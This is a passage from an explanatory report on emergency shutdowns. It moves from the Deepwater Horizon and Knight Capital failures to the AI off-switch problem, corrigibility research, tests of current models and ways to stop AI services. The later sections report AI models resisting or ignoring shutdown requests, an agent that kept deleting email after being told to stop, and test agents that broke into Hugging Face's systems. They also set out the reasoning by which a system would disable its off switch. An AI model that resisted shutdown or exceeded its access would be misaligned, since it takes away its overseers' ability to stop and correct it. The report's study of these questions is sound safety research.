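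The crew and the companies had tested the preventer every week, but mainly the functions they needed for ordinary drilling. The weekly test closed the blades at low pressure, whereas the deadman used a separate high-pressure function. American regulations did not require a test of that function, and neither they nor industry guidance required a test of the deadman itself. A 2003 study for the regulator had warned that the first sign of a dead battery or sensor would be "failure to operate when needed".

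Regulators began to require deadman tests after the accident, but the Chemical Safety Board showed that these could still miss the same faults. In the industry's procedure in 2014, the crew cut the power and hydraulic supply and checked that the blades closed. With fresh batteries, the Deepwater Horizon's system could have passed, because one working pod is enough to close the blades. The second pod is there for reliability, but it also hides a fault in the first. The manufacturer's factory test avoids this by running the sequence separately through each of the four electronic modules in the pods. It also cuts the power and hydraulics in both orders, which would have revealed the blue pod's wiring fault.

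Even a perfect deadman might not have sealed the well. Oil & Gas Journal's *Government releases DNV's findings on Deepwater Horizon BOP* reported that, according to the official forensic examination, the drill pipe had bent off-centre and the blades could not close fully around it. The Chemical Safety Board thinks the pipe buckled after the crew briefly sealed the well with a different ram, which created a large pressure difference between the inside and outside of the pipe. When the blades then cut partway through the pipe, the oil began to flow again. If this is right, the crew's success in sealing the well helped cause the backup to fail. Other investigators have explained the buckling differently, and the board says it can't rule out all of their explanations.

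Crews usually test a blowout preventer's blades by closing them on an open hole, because cutting pipe can damage them. Such a test could not have revealed that, for most of the drilling at Macondo, the rig was using pipe too large for the blades to cut reliably. A National Academies study recommended testing blowout preventers under the flow and high pressure of a real blowout, according to E&P's *Deepwater Horizon disaster could drive BOP redesign*.

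### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

A shutdown can come too late even when it involves no machinery. On 1 August 2012, order-routing software at Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, flooded the market with unwanted trades for 45 minutes before the firm could stop it. The firm lost over $460 million.

*In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, traces the problem to an update a few days earlier. A technician copied new code to seven of the router's eight servers but missed the last one, which still held a program that Knight had stopped using in 2003. That program originally had a counter that stopped it when a customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the software and did not retest the old program. When the new orders accidentally started the old program, it could not detect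 when an order was complete, and it generated four million trades from 212 customer orders.

Before the market opened, Knight's system sent staff 97 emails mentioning an error, but the firm hadn't designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. Senior employees saw a huge position building up almost as soon as trading began. But the firm had no procedure for halting the router if it malfunctioned, and the SEC found that technicians needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. They left the router connected while they searched for the cause. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working, which made those servers run the old program too.

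In terms of the six steps, the staff had noticed the harm and probably knew roughly where it came from. They could have stopped the trades without finding the faulty server by disconnecting the whole router. That would also have interrupted legitimate business, which may be why they tried a repair first.

Knight had reviewed its controls the year before. According to the SEC, the reviewers mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. The firm's main risk-monitoring tool also depended on someone watching it, did not display the trading limits, and fell behind when trading was heavy, as trading was bound to be in this kind of emergency.

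In the United States, the SEC's market access rule, adopted in 2010, already required brokers to use controls that automatically block orders that exceed preset financial limits or appear to be duplicates, so that nobody would have to decide to stop them. Knight agreed to pay $12 million in the first case that the SEC (2013) brought under the rule. Since 2018, European Union rules have also required firms that trade by algorithm to have a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders.

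Cancelling unexecuted orders would not have been enough for Knight. The market filled its orders within moments, so the firm also needed to block new ones. Even then, it would have held stocks it never meant to buy and owed others it never meant to sell. By the time the router stopped, those positions came to about $3.5 billion and $3.15 billion, respectively.

### Disabling the safeguard and keeping the machine

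Workers sometimes defeat a safeguard deliberately. Many machines have an interlock, a switch that cuts the power when someone opens a guard. A worker can tape the switch down, or hold a spare magnet against it, and run the machine with the guard open.

A survey published in 2006 by the HVBG, then the federation of Germany's industrial accident insurers, estimated that people had bypassed about 37% of the protective devices on metalworking machines, either permanently or some of the time. The estimate came from questionnaires, not inspections, and covers one industry in one country two decades ago. People may also be reluctant to admit to bypassing a guard, which would make the true figure higher.

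According to the HVBG, workers bypass guards largely for practical reasons, such as to work faster, to see what the tool is doing, or to set up the machine and clear faults without stopping it each time. If a machine jams ten times in a shift and the interlock adds two minutes to clearing each jam, the worker loses 20 minutes a shift, while the accident that the interlock prevents may never happen to him. If his employer pays by output, he also earns more by bypassing the guard.

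People can also disable an alarm's automatic trigger. Mike Williams, the Deepwater Horizon's chief electronics technician, testified that the rig's general alarm was set not to sound automatically, because managers did not want false alarms waking people at three in the morning. Transocean, which owned the rig, defended the setting as accepted maritime practice.

A bypass can matter far more than a hardware fault. If workers bypass an interlock for one shift in 20, its probability of failure on demand is at least 0.05, however reliable the switch is. A scheduled test may not reveal this, since a worker who knows the technician is coming can remove the bypass beforehand.

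Warnings and punishments don't remove the reason for the bypass. A designer can do more to prevent it by giving the machine a slow mode for setting up and clearing jams, which runs with the guard open while the worker holds an enabling switch. ISO 14119, the standard for interlocks, tells designers to consider what people would gain from defeating the device and to reduce that incentive.

### What a full test covers

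A shutdown can fail anywhere between the first sign of danger and the safe state, so a good test covers the whole path:

1. It starts with the dangerous condition, or a close imitation of it. At Texas City, that meant raising the liquid and not the float.
2. It uses the emergency functions and not just the everyday ones, and it tries each backup with the others switched off.
3. It puts the system under a realistic load, such as a heavy wheel at full speed or a trading system at its busiest. The European trading rules require a yearly stress test at twice the highest message volume of the previous six months.
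4. It involves the people who would be on duty, without telling them the cause in advance. If they need a manager's permission to stop the machine, they have to get it during the test.
5. It continues until the system reaches its safe state, and someone times it.

Engineers should repeat the relevant parts of a shutdown test after every repair or software update, as well as on a schedule. The breakers at the Salem nuclear plant failed within weeks of maintenance, and an untested change left Knight Capital's old trading program without the counter that stopped it from sending more shares than a customer had ordered.

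Few organisations can do all of this at once. Engineers won't start a blowout to test a preventer, and shutting down a chemical plant for a drill is expensive and has its own risks. They can instead test the path in overlapping pieces, for example by cutting sample pipe in a workshop and running the control system on the rig. The pieces have to overlap because a fault may lie in the connection between two parts that each work separately.

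They also need to decide beforehand what counts as a pass. Suppose that a trading firm could survive a loss of $100 million and that a runaway program would cost it $10 million a minute, as Knight's did. The firm would have ten minutes to stop the program. If its staff take 12 minutes in a drill to agree to disconnect the system, the firm has failed, even if the disconnection works.

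## Would an AI system let itself be switched off?

The breakers at the Salem nuclear plant stuck because of wear and neglect. Unlike a breaker, an AI system that plans ahead might be able to predict that its operators will want to shut it down, and act to prevent it. Its designers therefore have to ask whether its goal would give it a reason to do so.

Researchers mostly study this question as a problem in decision theory. They say a machine *prefers* one outcome to another if its program ranks the first higher and chooses actions accordingly, whether or not the machine feels anything. A machine's *beliefs* are just the probabilities its program assigns.

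### Why almost any goal favours staying on

Suppose a robot's only goal is to fetch a cup of coffee, and there is a 10% chance that someone will switch it off on the way. If the robot leaves the switch alone, it succeeds at most 90% of the time. If it can disable the switch without otherwise reducing its chance of success, it removes that risk. A program that always picks the action most likely to produce coffee will therefore disable the switch. This is the reasoning behind Russell's reply to LeCun. Steve Omohundro had made the general argument in 2008, and philosophers now call a means that serves many different goals *instrumentally convergent*.

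Simple programs already behave a little like this. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) cites an experiment with game-playing programs driven by "curiosity", which steered them towards the unfamiliar. They learned to avoid dying, even in games where death only sent them back to the start, because the start had become too familiar.

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad says he thinks the argument moves too quickly from what would help a machine to what it would do. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank to get it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Similarly, a robot would have a reason to disable its switch, but if it gave enough weight to its owner's wishes, it could leave the switch alone, even if that meant it sometimes failed to bring the coffee.

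It is harder to say whether real systems will have such a counterweight. Thorstad asked GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer quickly, and then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused, saying that the aim was to save lives. This suggests that language models don't interpret instructions as literally as the coffee robot does, but an answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of what a system would do if it could act.

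Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar (2023) argued that training may not prevent an AI system from avoiding shutdown. Thorstad explains their reasoning in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026). Many goals would produce the same good behaviour in training, and Krakovna and Kramar assume that a system is equally likely to learn any of them. Suppose the system then faces an unfamiliar situation where it can either shut down or move to another state that it can keep returning to. For every goal that ranks shutdown highest, there is another that swaps the rewards for shutdown and the other state. This second goal fits the training just as well but favours staying on, provided the system cares enough about the distant future. With more such states, more goals favour staying on, so the share that favours shutdown can become arbitrarily small.

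The argument is weakest in assuming that training reveals nothing about behaviour in unfamiliar situations. Thorstad replies that a model that has learned not to steal garden snakes is unlikely to steal an albino one. Models generalise, though imperfectly, so we can infer little about how likely a system is to learn a goal that favours shutdown from the share of possible goals that do.

### The off-switch game

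The coffee robot is certain of its goal. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked what would change if a robot aimed to do what a person wanted but didn't know exactly what that was.

In their game, the robot is considering an action that is worth some amount *U* to the person. She knows *U*, but the robot has only a probability for each possible value. The robot moves first and has three options:

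- It can act at once and bypass her, for example by disabling its off switch. She gets *U*.
- It can propose the action and wait. If she allows it, she gets *U*. If she switches the robot off, she gets 0.
- It can switch itself off. She gets 0.

The robot's payoff is the same as hers. If she is perfectly rational, she allows the action when *U* is positive and switches the robot off when it is negative. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that waiting is then never worse for the robot than the other two options, and that it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks *U* could be either positive or negative. The robot gains by waiting because it learns from her decision whether the action would be good for her. If she switches it off, the action would have lowered her payoff, and therefore the robot's too.

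Take an action that is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth

0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2

Deferring to a faultless person is worth

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

because she lets the good action go ahead and stops the bad one. The robot therefore gains 4 by leaving its switch alone. That is the harm the action might do, weighted by its probability, which she prevents.

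Real people make mistakes when they override machines. Suppose she needlessly stops a good action at a rate *f* and misses a bad one at a rate *m*. Deferring is then worth

0.6 × (1 − f) × 10 − 0.4 × m × 10 = 6 − 6f − 4m

| Person | Needless stops (f) | Missed stops (m) | Value of deferring | Better choice for the robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faultless | 0 | 0 | 6 | Defer |
| Misses half the bad actions | 0 | 0.5 | 4 | Defer |
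| Never presses the switch | 0 | 1 | 2 | No difference |
| Stops half the good actions | 0.5 | 0 | 3 | Defer |
| Stops four-fifths of the good actions | 0.8 | 0 | 1.2 | Bypass |
| Decides by tossing a coin | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | Bypass |

If the person's only mistake is failing to stop bad actions, bypassing her is never better. At worst, she never presses the switch, and the robot does what it would have done without her. Needless stops can make bypassing her better because they prevent good actions. If she makes no other mistakes, this happens once she stops more than two-thirds of the good actions. If she also fails to stop half the bad ones, the threshold falls to one-third.

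The example of the person who tosses a coin shows why the robot's reason to defer depends on her judgement. If she stops the robot with probability *q* whether the action is good or bad, then *f* is *q* and *m* is 1 − *q*, so deferring is worth 2 − 2*q*, which is less than 2 unless *q* is zero. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this sort of stop to lightning, which a robot has good reason to protect itself from.

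If she makes both errors at the same rate, the robot should defer when she is right more than 60% of the time. The robot would be right 60% of the time if it assumed that the action was good, so in this version of the game it should defer exactly when her judgement is more accurate than its own.

### How confidence weakens the result

The robot in the example is quite unsure of itself. If it becomes more confident that the action is good, it has less to gain from asking and tolerates fewer needless stops:

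| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Acting at once | Deferring to a faultless person | Needless stops above which bypassing is better, if there are no missed stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 67% |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 11% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0% |

A robot that is certain defers only to someone who never stops it needlessly, and only because deferring doesn't reduce its payoff. In practice, waiting for an answer takes time. If asking reduced the unsure robot's payoff by more than 4, it would do better to bypass even a person who never makes mistakes.

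Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a more general formula for a robot whose belief about *U* follows a bell curve with mean *μ* and variance *σ²*:

Gain from deferring = σ² × (average sensitivity of the person's decision to U) − |μ| × (probability that she overrules the robot)

"Sensitivity" is how sharply the person's chance of allowing the action rises as the action gets better. Deferring therefore becomes more attractive when the robot is unsure how good the action is and the person can tell good actions from bad ones. The second term is what the robot would lose if her interventions were random.

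A robot should sometimes act without giving a person the chance to switch it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, and say it would be irresponsible to offer the child an off switch. The car knows fairly well what it should do, and the toddler's decision to press the button would reveal very little. But a car that wrongly judged a competent adult to be as unreliable as the toddler would deny the adult an off switch for the same reason.

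Ordinary training may make people look less reliable than they are. Developers often ask people to choose the better of two answers, and many don't let them say that they can't compare the two. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, show that someone forced to choose may pick one answer today and the other tomorrow. A machine can mistake this inconsistency for error, and if it is also certain about what the person wants, it will conclude that it should act without deferring to them.

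Designers can't solve the problem by making a robot as uncertain as possible about what people want, because the robot would then have no basis for choosing which actions to propose. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot with more uncertainty than the evidence warrants has a stronger reason to defer but is less useful, and that this loss of usefulness grows with the number of actions it can choose from.

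Later work examined the game's other assumptions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had assumed particular forms for the robot's beliefs and the person's mistakes. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) dropped those assumptions and showed that the robot's best move depends on just five statistics. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) considers cases where the robot and the person have different information. It found that giving extra information to either one can make the robot defer more or less.

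In the game, the person is also the robot's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with another source might disable its switch, learn what it needs to know, and then decide whether to act. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), deference therefore depends on where a machine can get its information and on how accurate its confidence is.

### A machine that is certain and wrong

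In the off-switch game, the robot's probabilities are correct. Suppose a programming error makes the robot in the example certain that its action is worth +10. The person stops it 40% of the time, always with good reason, but the robot counts every stop as needless. It correctly values deferring at 6 but values acting at once at 10, when the true value is 2, so it bypasses her.

Carey (2017) developed this objection in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the framework behind the off-switch game, a machine learns what a person values from her actions. In Carey's scenarios, the machine chooses between a safe option worth 1 and a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. There is a 10% chance that its code has a plus sign where there should be a minus, which makes the possible loss look like a large gain. A machine with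 this error takes the risky option whatever the person tells it.

The error coincides with the harmful outcome 5% of the time, which alone lowers the average result by 2.5. No other outcome is worth more than 2, so the average is negative whatever the person does. A shutdown command doesn't help, because the faulty machine calculates that it should ignore the command.

The result improves if programmers hard-code the machine to obey the shutdown command whatever it calculates. The person can then ask for the safe option and order a shutdown if the machine disobeys, which gives an average value of 0.9. But if the faulty machine can find a route that avoids the point where the command takes effect, it uses that route and the average becomes negative again.

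Carey chose the numbers, so they aren't evidence of how common such errors would be. But people want a shutdown button for cases in which something else has gone wrong, so a button that works only when the designers have specified the machine's goal and beliefs correctly may fail when people need it most. Carey argues instead for a small, simple shutdown module that engineers can check independently and that overrides everything else, as an emergency stop does on a factory machine. The hard part is ensuring that the rest of the system has no incentive to damage or avoid the module.

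### Making a machine indifferent to the switch

Nate Soares and colleagues framed the problem more broadly in 2015. They called a system *corrigible* if it tolerated or helped with its programmers' attempts to change it or turn it off, and did not manipulate or deceive them. A corrigible system would also tend to repair broken safety measures, such as shutdown buttons, and would preserve its programmers' ability to correct it as it developed. They also wanted any AI systems it created to obey shutdown commands.

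These conditions are stricter than requiring the machine to stop when someone presses the button. A machine would fail to meet them if it responded to the button but talked people out of pressing it, or if it shut down but left an uncontrollable copy running.

One proposal is to reward the machine for shutting down. Carey shows that the size of the reward is hard to get right, because if it is very large, even a machine that works perfectly shuts itself down and does nothing useful. Stuart Armstrong suggested in 2010 that a machine should receive exactly the reward it would have expected from staying on, so that it had no reason to seek or avoid shutdown.

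According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the best that Soares and his colleagues could achieve was a machine indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off. This indifference is fragile. In Carey's version, the machine leaves the button alone if it would lose slightly by avoiding it, but avoids the button if it would gain slightly, perhaps because it could use the button's parts for something else. An indifferent machine also has no reason to repair a broken button, which was one of the things Soares and his colleagues wanted it to do.

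Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong (2016) studied a different problem, which arises when people interrupt a machine while it is still learning. A delivery robot whose operator often stops it at a busy crossing earns less reward on that route, so it may learn to avoid the crossing and thereby the operator's control. Orseau and Armstrong treated each interruption as a temporary, forced change in the robot's behaviour. They showed that some learning methods arrive at the same behaviour as if nobody had interfered, provided the interruptions are not too frequent. These methods are *off-policy*, meaning that they can learn the best behaviour while the machine is doing something else.

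This result keeps interruptions from distorting what a machine learns, but it doesn't ensure that leaving the switch alone is the best way for the machine to achieve its goal. A machine that could predict that disabling the switch would produce more deliveries could still have a reason to disable it.

### Thornley's theorems and incomplete preferences

The philosopher Elliott Thornley (2024) tried to identify why it is difficult to design a machine that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. He proved that, under certain conditions, a machine will try to prevent the press if it prefers the outcome it expects without one, and will try to cause the press if it prefers the outcome it expects with one. He also argued that any useful machine will often have one of these preferences, because it can tell better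 outcomes from worse ones, and the outcomes with and without shutdown would be exactly equal only by coincidence.

Most of Thornley's conditions are standard in decision theory. For example, a machine that ranks X at least as high as Y, and Y at least as high as Z, must rank X at least as high as Z. A more debatable condition is that the machine has no preference about whether it interferes with the button, only about the results.

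Thorstad objects that this leaves out the effect of a request. His dog would rather eat something disgusting off the pavement than leave it, but drops it when told to. A machine might similarly prefer to keep running until someone asks it to stop. It might take the request as evidence that continuing is dangerous, as in the off-switch game, or give some weight to obeying people. Thorstad argues that anyone who expects a machine to cause a catastrophe after an emphatic warning must explain why it would do neither. Carey's faulty machine is one possible explanation, but it is a constructed example, and nobody knows how likely an advanced system is to resemble it.

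Thornley proposes giving the machine *incomplete preferences*. It would prefer one possible future to another only if it ran for the same length of time in both. It might prefer making five deliveries in an hour to making three in an hour, but it would have no preference between three deliveries in one hour and 30 in ten hours.

Having no preference is different from being indifferent. If you are indifferent between two holidays, a £1 discount on one should make you prefer it, but if you can't compare them, the discount may make no difference. Similarly, a small gain from avoiding the button makes Carey's indifferent machine favour avoiding it, but may not affect a machine that doesn't rank long futures against short ones.

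Carissa Cullen and colleagues (2026), including Thornley, trained simple software agents to behave this way. The agents collected coins on a small grid and could make the game last longer by moving onto a button. The researchers rewarded them for choosing randomly between short and long games and for collecting as many coins as possible in whichever they chose. The agents learned to do both almost perfectly.

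Thorstad argues that such training makes machines much less effective. Suppose a short game offers one coin and a long game offers 100. An ordinary agent always chooses the long game and collects 100, while an agent that chooses each game half the time averages 50.5. This loss grows without limit as coins are added to the long game. The second agent still gets a perfect score on Cullen's measure of usefulness, because the measure compares it only with the best possible result for a game of the same length.

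How much this matters depends on what the button represents. If pressing it delays a shutdown that people want, the machine is meant to give up the coins for the sake of safety. If it represents recharging a battery or avoiding a collision, most owners would want the machine to press it every time. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of usefulness differs from the word's ordinary meaning.

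### Putting shutdown above everything else

Benavoli and colleagues propose keeping the machine's preference for working longer but ranking obedience to a shutdown instruction above it. The machine would then prefer to shut down when told to and to stay on otherwise, so it would have no reason to cause its own shutdown.

The obvious way to make a machine accept shutdown is to give it a bonus for obeying. Suppose the bonus is 100 points and each completed task is worth 10. A machine that could complete 11 more tasks by evading shutdown would earn 110 points, so it would evade. A larger bonus only raises the number of extra tasks that would make evasion worthwhile. An infinite bonus would always be enough, but infinity plus 10 is no greater than infinity plus 5, so the machine's total reward would no longer depend on how well it did its work.

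Benavoli and colleagues therefore use *lexicographic* preferences, which work like alphabetical order. In a dictionary, the second letters of two words affect their order only if the first letters are the same. The machine would likewise first compare whether two options obey the shutdown instruction, and compare how well they do its work only if they tie. No amount of work could then outweigh obedience, but the machine could still distinguish a good job from a poor one.

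Absolute priorities cause trouble when outcomes are uncertain. Benavoli and colleagues give the example of a robot that ranks "do not kill" above everything else. Driving always carries some risk of killing someone, so the robot might refuse to drive to fetch a coffee. They think shutdown is easier because the instruction is clear and people can prepare for the consequences, for example by having a pilot ready to take over from an autopilot. But a machine that ranks shutdown first could have a similar problem. Taken literally, the ranking would require it to neglect its work and guard the button all day if that slightly improved its chance of receiving a shutdown instruction.

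The proposal is also far from ready for engineers to use. Benavoli and colleagues found that a machine could easily fail to learn the ranking from examples of people's choices, especially if the examples didn't record whether the person wanted the machine to shut down. They suggest building the ranking in directly, but leave how to do so to future work.

### Machines that aim to be shut down

A machine whose goal is to be shut down has no reason to stay on. Conitzer explores making shutdown an AI system's main goal and useful work its second, an idea that Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson had also developed.

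The designers would put the shutdown button behind a barrier that only a dangerously capable system could get past. A weaker system couldn't reach the button, so it would work on the task people had given it. A system that turned out to be more powerful than expected would get through and switch itself off. Conitzer compares this to a safety valve that opens when the pressure gets too high.

The system might, however, shut itself down in a harmful way. It could create other AI systems to make sure it stayed off, or make large changes to the world while preparing to shut down. It might also spend its time looking for a way to reach the button instead of working. In another of Conitzer's scenarios, people come to depend on a system that has run safely for years, and then it finds a way to switch itself off.

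Conitzer sketches a proof that the method would prevent anyone from building a dangerous system, but it needs four strong assumptions:

1. Every dangerous system has a weaker predecessor that is already capable enough to reach the button.
2. People build and test such a predecessor first.
3. It presses the button immediately.
4. People then stop building more powerful systems.

The fourth assumption is that people would be willing to stop. A company whose product kept switching itself off would be tempted to strengthen the barrier and try again, which would defeat the purpose of the valve.

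### Tests of current models

Controlled tests in 2025 and 2026 found that some AI models interfered with attempts to shut them down. Researchers disagree about whether this is evidence of self-preservation or whether the models, given conflicting instructions to finish a task and to allow a shutdown, put the task first.

The most detailed evidence comes from a study of 13 models by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, which Thorstad reviews. An explicit instruction to allow shutdown almost eliminated resistance in two of the three models that resisted most, but the third, Grok 4, still resisted 72% of the time. Telling Grok 4 that shutdown took priority over every other instruction reduced this to 2%. Researchers at Google DeepMind then found that clearer instructions eliminated resistance in three leading models. Resistance also disappeared when they told the models that a more capable system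 would replace them, whereas a drive to survive should have increased it.

These results favour the conflicting-instructions explanation, but some evidence doesn't fully fit it. According to Benavoli and colleagues, Schlatter's team found that most models resisted more when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt than in the user's message. The system prompt contains the developer's standing instructions, which models are supposed to prioritise over the user's.

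The two explanations also overlap. The coffee robot has no wish to live and resists shutdown only because its task is unfinished. A model that keeps working because it prioritizes its task is doing something similar, whether or not better wording would have stopped it. If a model stops only when the instruction is worded a certain way, that is itself a weakness, as Summer Yue found when her agent ignored three orders to stop deleting her email. Still, none of the tasks in Schlatter's study would have done significant harm, so the study didn't test whether a model would resist shutdown when continuing was obviously dangerous.

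In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) measured how often models fail to stop when asked. They inserted stop requests into recordings of AI agents at work and tested how seven models responded. The models could check a digital signature to confirm a request was genuine. The models failed to comply with 0.8% of requests in one set of programming tasks, 3.6% in another, and 1.4% in recorded sessions with real software developers.

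The researchers also ran the two sets of programming tasks without the signature check, and planted fake stop requests in data that the models read during the second set. The table gives the results for that set:

| Model | Did not comply, with signature check | Did not comply, without check | Obeyed a fake request, without check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
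| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |

Without the signature check, the models that most readily obeyed genuine shutdown requests were also the easiest to stop with fake ones. Designers of escalator stop buttons face a similar trade-off between missed stops and needless ones. The check eases this trade-off by letting a model tell genuine requests from fake ones, and six of the seven models obeyed genuine requests more often when they had it.

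Doubt about who sent a request doesn't explain every failure, however. In the developer sessions, 61% of the responses that did not comply came after the check had confirmed that the request was genuine. In about a quarter of the failures in those sessions, the model's stated reason was that the task came first. Another model, Kimi K3, treated a warning about its computing budget as a reason to hurry, although the message told it to stop. In 18.5% of the failures in the developer sessions, the model agreed to stop but chose the option for postponing, which was more like a misunderstanding. A model's stated reason may not be what caused its behaviour.

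None of these percentages measures how often AI systems resist shutdown in everyday use. Biyani and colleagues replayed recorded sessions, and a model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. Perez found only two cases of a system resisting interruption among his 1,213 incidents, but an agent that carried on for another minute and did no damage would not make the news. To measure a real-world rate, companies would have to log every stop request that people send to working agents and what each agent did next. That rate would matter most for agents that people can stop only by asking, since a control outside the model, such as one that cuts off its access to other systems, does not depend on the model's compliance.

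## How can a large AI service be shut down, and who may order it?

Shutting down an AI system from outside doesn't require its cooperation, but the operator has to choose which part to stop. A large AI service depends on user accounts, programs that carry out the model's instructions, servers that may be in several countries, and the electricity that powers them. Different people control these parts, and stopping one can leave the others working.

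### Four places to stop it

The company can usually act fastest by closing the service to users, either by suspending accounts or by refusing new requests at the gateway that connects apps and customers' software to the model. This works well against people who are misusing the model. But the model stays loaded on the servers, and the company's own staff and agents may still be using it. Requests that have already passed the gateway may also run to the end. This hardly matters for a chatbot's reply, but an agent might have hours of work left.

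Another way to stop an agent is to cut off its access to other systems. An agent needs passwords, digital keys and network links to get into an email account or a company's files. If someone revokes the keys and blocks the links, the model can keep producing instructions, but nothing will carry them out. Revocation is often slow or incomplete. Many online services issue temporary passes that stay valid until they expire, even after someone closes the account behind them. With an hour left on a pass, an agent that takes one action a second could take 3,600 more actions. The agent may also have created new keys, or handed part of the job to another program that has its own. The keys often belong to a customer or an outside service, so the AI company may be unable to revoke them.

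Stopping the servers that run the model ends its output for everyone. The operator needs an accurate list of those servers, since a popular model runs as many copies, some of them perhaps in other companies' data centres. Operators commonly use software that restarts failed servers automatically, which would undo the stop unless they turn that software off first. ISO 13850 addresses the same danger on factory machines by requiring a stop to last until someone deliberately releases it. Programs that the model has already started elsewhere can run without it, so a payment it scheduled for midnight will still go out.

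Cutting power to the chips stops everything in the building, including the work of unrelated customers. It also takes more than disconnecting the grid supply, because data centres have batteries and generators to keep them running through a power cut. A sudden loss of power erases the machines' working memory, which investigators may want. It doesn't erase the model's weights, which are stored on disks, so the company can start the model again later.

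| Where people stop the service | Who can usually do it | What may keep running |
|---|---|---|
| User access | The AI company, or a cloud company that resells the model | Requests already accepted, and the company's internal use |
| An agent's keys and network links | Whoever issued the keys or runs the network | The model itself, and programs with other keys |
| The servers running the model | The AI company or its cloud provider | Scheduled jobs, programs the agent started elsewhere, and copies on servers missing from the list |
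| The chips or the power | The data centre's owner | Copies in other data centres, and instructions already sent |

Cutting a harmful agent's access keys and network links first keeps its records intact and leaves other users' work undisturbed. If that fails, the operator can stop the servers. Nobody can rely on one layer alone, though. Perez argues that the law should require companies to stay able to stop an agent at every site where possible, let authorities order a stop at the infrastructure level, and provide fallbacks that do not depend on AI.

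None of these controls works once a developer has published a model's weights. The developer can take down the official download, but it can't delete copies that people already have, and withdrawing the licence only gives it grounds to sue those who keep using the model. A cloud provider can refuse to host a copy, which might stop some users because the largest models need expensive hardware, but others will have their own. Stolen weights present the same problem.

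### Stops in 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It was the same model as Claude Mythos 5, but with filters that diverted requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Mythos 5 was open only to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers. On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic could not sort users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

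According to an Axios headline that Perez cites, the company had a 90-minute deadline to take Fable 5 down, though the shutdown may have taken more or less time. Either way, the company withdrew a widely used product very quickly once the government insisted. The government had wanted to cut off only some users, but the service lacked a control that precise. A company that wants to be able to cut off only some users has to build that control in advance.

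The government never published the directive or its legal basis. It cited a demonstrated way to bypass the model's safeguards, but disclosed no specific national-security finding. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and already known, that other public models could do comparable things, and that nobody had shown any harm. The company agreed that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in statute.

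The government had begun to loosen its restrictions on Mythos by 26 June, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again on 1 July, 19 days after the order. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the demonstrated method. Perez points out that existing rules on stopping AI contain almost nothing about this kind of conditional restart.

The following month, during an internal OpenAI test of its models' hacking ability, about 700 of some 1,200 agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for hosting and sharing AI models. Hugging Face's security team, which used its own AI agents, detected and stopped the intrusion, as OpenAI acknowledged in a statement on 21 July. The team did not know who was responsible. According to Perez, OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents four days later.

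Hugging Face could therefore skip most of the second step in stopping a machine, which is attributing the harm. It only had to notice that someone was in its systems and shut them out. This is probably the easiest kind of stop to get people to make, because the victim holds the control, wants to use it and loses little by doing so. But Hugging Face could protect only itself, because it didn't control the agents or the servers that ran them. It couldn't have stopped the agents from moving on to another target. OpenAI could have stopped them, but it didn't yet know that it needed to.

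OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused training aimed at new releases for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. After another incident on 20 September, it stopped the training run involved. It then said it would pause other training and testing of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools, until it was confident in additional safeguards. The Associated Press instead linked this pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites.

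These pauses are evidence that a leading developer will sometimes stop without an order, even when stopping harms its own interests. However, they followed embarrassing incidents and came while legislators were drafting bills, so they are weaker evidence of what a company would do if only its own staff knew of the problem. Models already in public use also keep running when a developer pauses training. No model tried to prevent its operator from shutting it down in any of the three episodes, so they don't test the harder case that Russell and others worry about.

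### What discourages a stop

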